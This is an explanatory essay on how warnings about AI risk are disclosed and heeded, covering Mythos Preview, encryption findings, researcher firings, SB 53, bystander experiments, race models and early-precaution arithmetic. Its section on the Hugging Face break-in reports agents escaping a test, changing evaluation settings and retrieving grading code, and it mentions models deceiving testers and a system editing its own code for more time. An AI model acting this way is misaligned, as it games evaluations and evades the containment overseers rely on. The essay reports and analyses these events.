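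Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that making them available to everyone would force companies to fix flaws much faster. It also explained that some testers had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because several early comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Outsiders who test a restricted model depend on its developer to give them the right version.

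Other companies have since made similar admissions. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios reported that the company would at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

A company can therefore announce in detail that its own model is dangerous, even when doing so has disadvantages for the company. But these dangers came from misuse, and announcing them also had advantages. Defenders needed the warning to know that they had to fix their software quickly, and customers could infer that a model able to break into software was also a very good programmer. If a company instead found that a model was working against it, announcing this would not attract customers, and the company would have to explain why its staff were still using the model. Anthropic's public risk report is a milder case,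 since it discussed misalignment but left out the examples that counted against the company's monitoring.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

OpenAI had tried something similar in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said it would hold back the full model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August. Two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full model in August. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. For GPT-2 itself this looks like a false alarm, though OpenAI had described the delay partly as practice for more capable models.

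Critics suspected a publicity stunt in 2019, and some suspected another in 2026. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* attributes part of the alarm to a deliberate public relations campaign for regulatory capture, or rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. It adds that the major intelligence powers have probably had similar capabilities for years. An expert quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that Anthropic was praising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. That objection was fair in the first few days, and outside evaluations such as the British tests and Epoch AI's review are the right way to answer it. Even Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes someone who said that the model found more flaws with weaker instructions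 than its predecessors did, which lowers the skill an attacker needs.

A warning can be good for business and also true. The greater harm of exaggeration is that it makes later warnings less believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 new models are truly dangerous and that companies always say so. If they also raise the alarm about a fifth of the harmless ones, there will be 24 alarms, and 19 of them will be false. If they do so for only one harmless model in fifty, about 7 alarms in 10 will be real. The public can't tell which case it is in until outsiders have checked many alarms. By Rabi's reasoning about Fermi's ten per cent, even the 21% chance in the first case would justify stopping to look, but people may not do so after 19 false alarms.

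### Half a warning about encryption

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing this kind of research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers used Mythos Preview to find attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

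Other findings that summer stayed secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was alarmed, partly because China might steal the work.

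The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team working closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that nobody involved had publicly confirmed or denied the report.

In late November, rumours began about the wrong discovery. Anthropic had privately shown several cryptographers theoretical results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some newer encryption methods. People speculated for days about a catastrophic break before Anthropic published the papers on 30 November. A group of cryptographers found no practical threat in them. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wishes everyone had waited patiently. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs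 in Cryptography* quotes a critic who instead blamed Anthropic, and everyone else who kept the secret for weeks, for causing needless panic.

Two days later the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, points out that the agency did not say which existing systems were affected. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement that gave some of the missing details.

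| Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|
| Both companies found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet | Which systems are weak |
| They found them while testing unreleased models | The methods, and exactly when |
| There is no immediate threat, and the US post-quantum standards are unaffected | How much computing power a real attack would take |
| Both will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 | Whether the NSA asked for a pause |

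The statement is accurate as far as anyone knows. But VandeHei says the companies had told the government "we could plausibly do it with enough computing power", and "not an immediate threat" leaves a different impression. Attentive readers could learn more from what companies did. According to Mowshowitz's timeline, Google and Mozilla announced the day after the NSA's advisory that they were moving away from P-256, a very common encryption standard.

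The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser thinks companies should keep finding weaknesses in encryption but disclose them carefully. She accepts in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that people need time to assess and repair a weakness before the details are published. But she argues that people trust encryption because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a handful of labs. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the argument, and Khaleej Times, in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this as apparent confirmation that the companies were still running their tests.

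Goldwasser seems right about withholding the details, but the timing of the general warning is harder to defend. Replacing encryption across a large organisation normally takes years, and anyone who copies encrypted messages today can read them later if the cipher is broken. A bank that first heard of the danger on 2 December had lost the months since summer, while the two AI companies knew to hurry. Governments already recommended the new standards, so they could have pressed harder for them without naming a weakness. The counterargument is that rivals would have inferred where to look from the NSA's sudden urgency.

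A government can meet the timing condition while the public knows nothing. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models without saying so publicly, and likens this to a secret regulatory regime. But under such secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether the government is blocking the right models, or whether it would notice if a company stopped sharing information with it.

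### Employees as a channel

If companies and governments keep quiet, an employee might still speak. On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, published a letter about their dismissal from OpenAI the week before. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of that summer's break-in at Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual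 property, which he denies.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, the company said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' letter. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors. But Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* notes that OpenAI gave no more specific reason for firing them.

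Without the evidence from that investigation, outsiders can't settle who is right. But the three researchers had been blunt in earlier public posts, which favours the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects these posts. Balesni had written, while employed at OpenAI, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had said he was quite unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

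OpenAI evidently tolerated general pessimism. It says it dismissed the employees over how they handled particular information, but outsiders would need that kind of information to judge a particular model. Because nobody else knows exactly what OpenAI considered unacceptable, the remaining colleagues have reason to be very cautious about sharing anything similar.

Other people have spoken publicly after leaving AI companies. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to an October report by Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that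 it slows down when it needs to.

These departures drew attention to the subject, but the two warnings, as reported, were about how the companies behave and did not show what any model can do. People who resign also lose access to new evidence, and they may have money at stake. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company, as Vox revealed in May of that year.

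### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model they release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

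SB 53 therefore covers internal deployment, but the public can't read those summaries. A developer must publish a report only once it makes a model available to others, so it can use one privately for months without publishing anything about it. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. An alarming test result does not count as a reportable incident, and most kinds of incident that do count require that somebody has already been hurt. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, and does so outside a test designed to provoke this.

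SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, and contractors and staff in unrelated jobs do not get this protection.

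The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code under which they send the office a detailed report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. The public sees a summary at most. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so most of these duties may not apply to a model that its developer never releases.

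European protection for whistleblowers is broader in some ways. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But it covers only breaches of the law, so an engineer who sees something frightening in an unreleased model may have no breach to report. Most engineers who work on frontier models are in the United States anyway.

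## Why do visible warnings often fail to bring action?

Even if an engineer speaks up or a company chooses to publish an alarming test result, everyone may see the warning and still not act on it. Psychologists have studied a small version of this problem since the 1960s, starting with an experiment in which a room filled with smoke.

### Smoke in a waiting room

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about city life and asked them to fill in a questionnaire first. After a few minutes, smoke began to drift into the waiting room through a small vent. The experimenters watched through one-way glass to see whether anybody would leave to report it. They stopped after six minutes, when the smoke made it hard to see.

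| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students | Somebody in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

In one experiment, 75% of students who were alone in a room filling with smoke reported it. If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report it, and had acted independently, somebody would have done so in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). But in five of the eight groups nobody did, even after smoke had filled the room, according to a textbook hosted by CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

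Most of the students who stayed had decided that there was no fire. They took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and a couple suspected a gas that would make them answer truthfully. Each could see two other people sitting calmly, which looked like evidence that nothing was wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately have doubts but mistake each other's composure for confidence.

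The samples were small, and the 10% is a single student. Later experiments on whether bystanders help in an emergency mostly found a similar effect, though it tended to be weaker. Barleben and O’Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a 1981 review of 56 comparisons, in 48 of which people helped more often alone than in groups. About 75% helped when alone, and fewer than 53% did in groups. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that other people's presence reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect.

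Researchers also found that the bystander effect shrinks when the danger is obvious. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of people who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those with a companion did. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of real conflicts in public places and found that somebody intervened about nine times out of ten, although PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* notes that the researchers counted even a calming touch as intervention.

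Seeing others do nothing holds people back most when they are unsure what they are looking at, and the evidence about AI usually leaves them unsure. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of research on how people leave burning buildings, reports that in studies of cinema audiences, seeing others stay put could stop people from leaving. It also cites a study in which experts relied less than untrained people on what others seemed to think. If that holds for AI, calm colleagues will reassure ministers more easily than they will reassure engineers, though most of an engineer's colleagues work for the same company.

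### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

Yudkowsky built his 2017 essay on the smoke experiment. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he can't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. People walk out anyway because everybody knows that everybody else has heard the alarm, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He thinks people who hesitate believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really unsure what the others will think of them.

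In Yudkowsky's view, no milestone in AI can make action safe in this way, because somebody can always explain it away. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned a little about progress in AI, but mainly that chess was easier for a machine than they had supposed. The first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so a sceptic who says that a task did not need real intelligence will often be right. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, was better evidence of general progress, but he admitted that nobody could say how long after such a victory to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can).

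Some leading researchers had written that they would believe AGI was near if they saw how to build it with current tools, if their own work stopped feeling difficult, or if their systems seemed intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky replied that researchers wouldn't see how to build AGI, or find their systems intelligent in conversation, until AGI had practically arrived. He said their work would never stop feeling difficult, because companies pay their best engineers to work on whatever is still hard. He was wrong about conversation, since chatbots have seemed intelligent to many people for years. But that didn't settle the argument about AGI, and this fits his larger point.

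Yudkowsky also doubted that the experts who called AGI distant were basing the claim on any model. At a conference where most of a distinguished panel agreed that it was far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One said that scores on a test of ambiguous pronouns, then between 50% and 60%, would not reach 80% or 90%. A paper that appeared within weeks of the conference reported a score of 70%. Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 AI researchers. One group gave a median of 121 years until machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, while another group, asked nearly the same question about every task, gave 44 years. The first group had worked through a list of individual jobs beforehand, which may have pushed its answer later, but a gap of 77 years suggests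 that many respondents had no firm view.

### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) agrees that people act less cautiously because they don't want to look frightened, but doubts that fire alarms fix this, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rang, and the people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, then readily followed a person in a vest who told them to leave. When a Woolworths shop burned in 1979, the ten people who died had all been in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay the bill, though Grace isn't sure how well supported that explanation is.

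Grace suggests that alarms help in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, give nervous people something to point to besides their own feelings, and make an unbearable noise, so even people who aren't worried have a reason to go outside. In schools and large institutions, anyone who stays inside may also have to argue with whoever is in charge. Most of these effects also work in weaker forms and don't require everyone to change their mind at once. With AI, for example, it is easier to ask "have you seen what this model did?" than to admit to a vague unease.

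Grace thinks that without an alarm, concern usually grows gradually. One person asks whether anybody else can smell something, another sniffs and agrees, and a third gets up to look. She names climate change, the ozone layer, recombinant DNA and COVID-19 as cases where people took many precautions although no single event had made caution respectable. CFCs and the Asilomar conference fit her account well. Leaded petrol fits it less well, because Henderson and others spoke up in good time but the discussion then stalled for forty years. Grace says this gradual process doesn't obviously seem adequate to the challenge of AI.

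Yudkowsky and Grace give different advice to people who are undecided. Yudkowsky advises acting now, because he thinks no clearer signal will come. Grace thinks the absence of an alarm is not in itself a reason to act. She advises people to keep reading the evidence and to correct for the tendency of everyone around them to look relaxed.

Events since 2017 have mostly gone as Grace would expect. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk without any accident to prompt them. But like people in the smoke-filled room who say they smell smoke and stay in their seats, they kept developing AI.

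Grace's most useful observation may be that people build fire alarms. Someone who isn't in the room, and so isn't worried about looking scared, decides beforehand how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone must do when it rings. A capability threshold resembles the first of these decisions, since it sets in advance what should trigger a warning. The company developing the technology usually also decides whether anyone has to act on that warning.

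### When the first alarm comes too early

Grace relies on people who are willing to be embarrassed by speaking first, but *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes how they can make later warnings harder. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. Yudkowsky and Soares also think LaMDA probably wasn't conscious, but they worry that the most easily alarmed person raises each concern first, while the technology is still too weak to justify it. Others correctly dismiss the concern, and everyone gets used to treating the subject as silly, which makes it difficult to raise again once the technology does justify it.

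People who make this argument list events that were once expected to shock the world. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering viruses and stealing nuclear codes, several models deceived their testers, and Sakana AI's research system tried to edit its own code to give itself more time. Each happened in a form too weak to threaten anyone, and by the time a slightly more serious case came, people were used to such events.

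This seems right as a tendency, but people sometimes take a warning seriously after first dismissing it. The first warnings about mirror life had little effect for three decades, until a group drew attention in 2024 with a detailed mechanism and a long technical report. OpenAI's false alarm over GPT-2 did not stop governments from taking Claude Mythos Preview seriously seven years later. In both cases the later warning came with better evidence, much of which outsiders could check. Lemoine's claim can't be revived in the same way, because nobody knows how to measure whether a machine is conscious. The effect is probably strongest for dangers that are hard to test. People who warn early could also make later warnings less likely to be dismissed by saying what the technology can't yet do and which new ability would make the danger real.

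### What a shock can do

A large disaster might overcome all this hesitation, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would do much good unless people had prepared for it. Their example in If Anyone Builds It is COVID-19. Before 2020, biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, which at its riskiest makes viruses deadlier or more contagious. Then a pandemic killed millions of people, and experts could not rule out a laboratory accident as the cause. A ban on the research would have affected few scientists and, in Yudkowsky and Soares's view, sacrificed only negligible benefits. Yet in August 2025 they wrote that the research continued around the world with few restrictions.

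That was roughly true of the world, but the United States had done more than the example suggests. In May 2024 the White House published a policy requiring extra review of the riskiest experiments. A year later, before that policy had time to work, President Trump issued an executive order directing agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to stop paying for it in countries such as China and Iran. The order set a 120-day deadline for a replacement policy, which passed in September 2025 without one. Internationally, countries adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 that calls for them to manage laboratory risks but bans no type of research. In 2026 they were still negotiating an annex that they had to settle before any country could sign the agreement.

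A much smaller shock than COVID-19 had brought a faster response. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Nobody died, but that October the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, and the pause lasted until December 2017. By 2014, scientists who opposed the experiments had been campaigning for several years. Nobody disputed what had gone wrong in the laboratories, whereas the origin of COVID-19 became a partisan argument. Agreement about the cause of a shock may matter more in bringing action than the number of deaths.

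Yudkowsky and Soares also note that some American officials wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq before the attacks of 11 September 2001. These officials used the attacks as their chance to do so, although Iraq had almost nothing to do with the attacks. A visible AI disaster could similarly strengthen any group that had a plan ready, including one that wanted to build more powerful AI sooner.

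Political scientists call such shocks focusing events. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews with people in and around the American government, describes problems, proposed solutions and political moods as usually developing separately. A law becomes possible when all three coincide, and the opportunity often passes quickly. Kingdon found that a disaster seldom puts a subject on the agenda by itself, and usually strengthens a concern that people already had.

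Thomas Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). Earthquakes led Congress to discuss how to reduce future damage, because an organised community of scientists and engineers was already pressing for that. Hurricanes had no equally strong community, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. Birkland also defines a focusing event as one that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. An incident inside an AI company may not meet that condition, since the company can know about it for weeks before anyone else does.

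One of the oil spills Birkland studied did lead to a law. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been arguing over oil spill liability bills since the 1970s. After the spill it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which made shipping companies liable for much more of the damage and required new tankers to have double hulls. The president signed it in August 1990, 17 months after the spill, but the law let some older tankers keep operating until 2015.

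Even when a proposal is ready, a well-organised opposition can outlast public outrage and defeat it. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Supporters of wider background checks for gun buyers had a proposal that most Americans favoured, but when the Senate voted on it four months later, it got 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, apply the case for preparation to AI. They work at MIRI and want an eventual worldwide halt to frontier AI development, but they accept that the political will for one may not exist yet. They therefore want governments to first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development if countries decide to. Someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary could still support having the option, though critics might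 fear that governments would be too quick to use it.

### Would a warning shot slow a race?

A warning might convince everybody and still change nothing, if each competitor believes that a rival will go ahead anyway. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model first posted in December 2025, gives a mathematical version of this argument. Two players race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if the system is safe, wins a prize *V*. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. With *π* as the chance that the system is safe, and nothing for second place, the payoffs are

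leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

A player deploys first if leading is better than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the decision depends only on whether *πV* is greater than *I*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. A warning shot then persuades both players that a catastrophe would be five times as bad as they had thought.

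| Believed cost of catastrophe | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 5,000 | −930 | −1,000 | 70 |

In Tan's model, there is a range of conditions in which both players would be better off if neither deployed, but each still prefers to deploy first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region" and shows that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. A warning can speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, because each then feels a duty to deploy first. A warning shot helps only if it changes the payoffs, for instance by leading to a law that makes the deployer alone pay for unsafe deployment, or to an agreement to share the prize.

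The result depends on the assumptions that both players suffer equally from a catastrophe and that holding back cannot prevent one, because the rival will deploy regardless. If there is instead a 10% chance that the rival will also hold back, the payoff from waiting becomes 0.9 × −200 = −180 in the first case and 0.9 × −1,000 = −900 in the second. Deploying first is still better than waiting in the first case (−130), but worse in the second (−930). In this example, a 10% chance of restraint by the rival is therefore enough for the warning shot to change the decision.

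Tan cites a 2025 RAND model that reaches the opposite conclusion, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI would outweigh the advantage of being first. He says the models differ because RAND's covers the decision to start racing, while his assumes the race is already under way. Which model fits AI depends on whether the American and Chinese governments, and the companies, can still influence each other's decisions. A warning shot could matter mainly by changing what each of them expects the others to do.

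### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an event OpenAI itself called a "warning shot". METR's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, five agents built on the work of others on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code.

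The incident was hard to dismiss because the agents had attacked a real company, but people could still disagree about what it meant. They could accurately say either that the agents were only trying to do well in a hacking test, or that hundreds of them had cooperated to break out of a test that was supposed to contain them.

The table counts the days from 19 July.

| Date | Response | Delay | Link to the break-in |
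|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | 9 days | Weak |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 120 days | Direct |
| 23 November | Guterres calls for a global framework | 127 days | Unclear |
| 30 November | Burnham calls for nations to keep humans in control | 134 days | Unclear |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports plans for EU investigations | 138 days | Direct, along with other incidents |

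The first response came so quickly that the break-in probably didn't cause it. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Collecting that many signatures from competing companies normally takes more than nine days, and the letter was about AI that does AI research, which already worried many AI researchers. The break-in may have persuaded some of them to sign.

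California's lawsuit would not exist in this form without the attack. According to the *Los Angeles Times* report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026), the state claims that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state could sue within four months because it relied on existing law. A court still has to decide whether the claim is right.

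The European Commission also had powers ready. Since 2 August 2026, two weeks after the agents got into OpenAI's computers, the AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. Legislators had passed the Act two years earlier for other reasons. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). On 4 December Reuters relayed Bloomberg's report that formal investigations could open that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers such tests, so the Commission may be unable to use its powers in this case.

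The effect on world leaders is much harder to judge. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). But he had already backed the idea of an international AI watchdog in 2023. In a November statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham was warning about a point at which AI improves itself without human direction, which is a different danger from agents breaking into a website. The resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI, the wave of results in mathematics and Amodei's proposals for legislation had also come between July and late November. The break-in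 probably gave both leaders a good example of something that already worried them, much as Kingdon would have predicted.

Tan's model suggests looking at what the companies stand to gain or lose. By that test, the lawsuit and the European powers matter more than the speeches because they could cost a developer money. But the largest fine for breaking these European rules is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company that expects to win the AI race might accept that. Anthropic released a stronger model on 9 November. Tan's model predicts this, but the company might also have released it because it thought it had the risks under control.

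It is too early to say the warning failed. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months, even though it built on years of draft bills. Britain may be less prepared for the next shock. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

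## When does it pay to act before the evidence is in?

If warnings often come too late or prompt no action, a government might do better to act before it has conclusive evidence. But it could then spend a great deal on a danger that doesn't exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI, whose abilities change quickly while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The problem closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma.

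Bengio and colleagues find solid evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future abilities, they have to rely on laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theory. Waiting for observed harm before acting is much riskier when the first harm could be a catastrophe than when it would be the first victims of an AI-assisted scam.

### A simple model of the choice

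The following model is only an illustration. A danger is real with probability *p*, and if nobody stops it, it costs *L*. A precaution costs *c*, now or later, and works completely if people take it in time. If they wait and the danger is real, they get a usable warning with probability *q* and take the precaution then. "Usable" means that enough time remains and that people act. Without a usable warning, the catastrophe happens. The average costs are

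acting now: *c*

waiting: *p*[*qc* + (1 − *q*)*L*]

so acting now is cheaper when

*c*/*L* < *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*)

Suppose *p* is 5%. Early action is then worth up to about 1% of *L* if real dangers give a usable warning 80% of the time, and up to about 4% if they do so only 20% of the time.

For example, if one of twenty suspected dangers is real, taking precautions against all of them costs 20*c*. Waiting costs 0.8*c* + 0.2*L* on average if there is an 80% chance of a usable warning about the real one. Acting early therefore costs an extra 19.2*c* on average and avoids an average loss of 0.2*L*. It is the better policy if *c* is less than 1/96 of *L*, even though nineteen of the twenty precautions would be unnecessary.

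If a catastrophe cost as much as ten years of world output, the two limits would be about five weeks and five months of output. Safety testing costs far less than either limit, but a permanent worldwide halt to AI might not. The limits are almost proportional to *p*, the chance of an AI catastrophe, and informed people's estimates of *p* differ by more than a factor of 100. Moving *q* from 80% to 20% changes the limit by only a factor of four. People who agree about how well warnings work can therefore still reach completely different conclusions about what to do.

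Late action usually costs more than early action, as Collingridge warned. But even if the late precaution cost ten times as much, the limit at *q* = 80% would rise only from 1.0% to 1.7% of *L*, because people who wait rarely have to pay for it.

False alarms also make waiting slightly worse. If a harmless technology sets off an alarm 10% of the time, and people then incur *c* needlessly, the limit rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. The indirect effects could be larger. If false alarms led people to ignore warnings, and *q* fell from 80% to 50%, the limit would be about 2.6%. But a history of false alarms is also a reason to lower *p*, and the earlier count of disputed cases was too uncertain to show by how much. Early precautions that prove unnecessary can use up public patience, as false alarms do.

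### When an early measure only half works

People who act early often don't know exactly how the harm would happen, so their measure may remove only a share *e* of the risk. It then matters a great deal whether they can still respond to a later warning. They might not be able to if acting early uses up the available money and political support, or commits everyone to a rule aimed at the wrong thing.

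If a later response is impossible, the average cost of acting early is *c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Acting early can then be the better choice only if *e* is greater than *q*, and the limit is *p*(*e* − *q*)/(1 − *pq*). If a later response is still possible, people who acted early also benefit from any warning about the remaining risk, and the limit becomes *pe*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *peq*). With *p* at 5% and an early measure that halves the risk, the limits are as follows.

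| Early measure | Usable warning 80% likely | Usable warning 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Removes all the risk | 1.0% of *L* | 4.0% of *L* |
| Halves the risk, later response possible | 0.5% of *L* | 2.0% of *L* |
| Halves the risk, later response impossible | Not worth taking | 1.5% of *L* |

When good warnings are likely, a mediocre measure that rules out a later response is worse than waiting, even if it is free, because it replaces an 80% chance of stopping the catastrophe with a 50% chance. The same measure is worth taking if people can correct or add to it later, as governments did with the Montreal Protocol.

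A measure that can be repealed also does less harm if the danger turns out not to exist. But a company that expects a rule to be repealed will put off the investments needed to comply with it. A rule that is easy to tighten or replace in response to new evidence, but not in response to lobbying, would avoid most of this problem, though such a rule is hard to write.

### Which mistake is harder to undo?

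Economists have studied irreversible choices mostly through examples from land and pollution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict an activity. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners who replace each uncertain value with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

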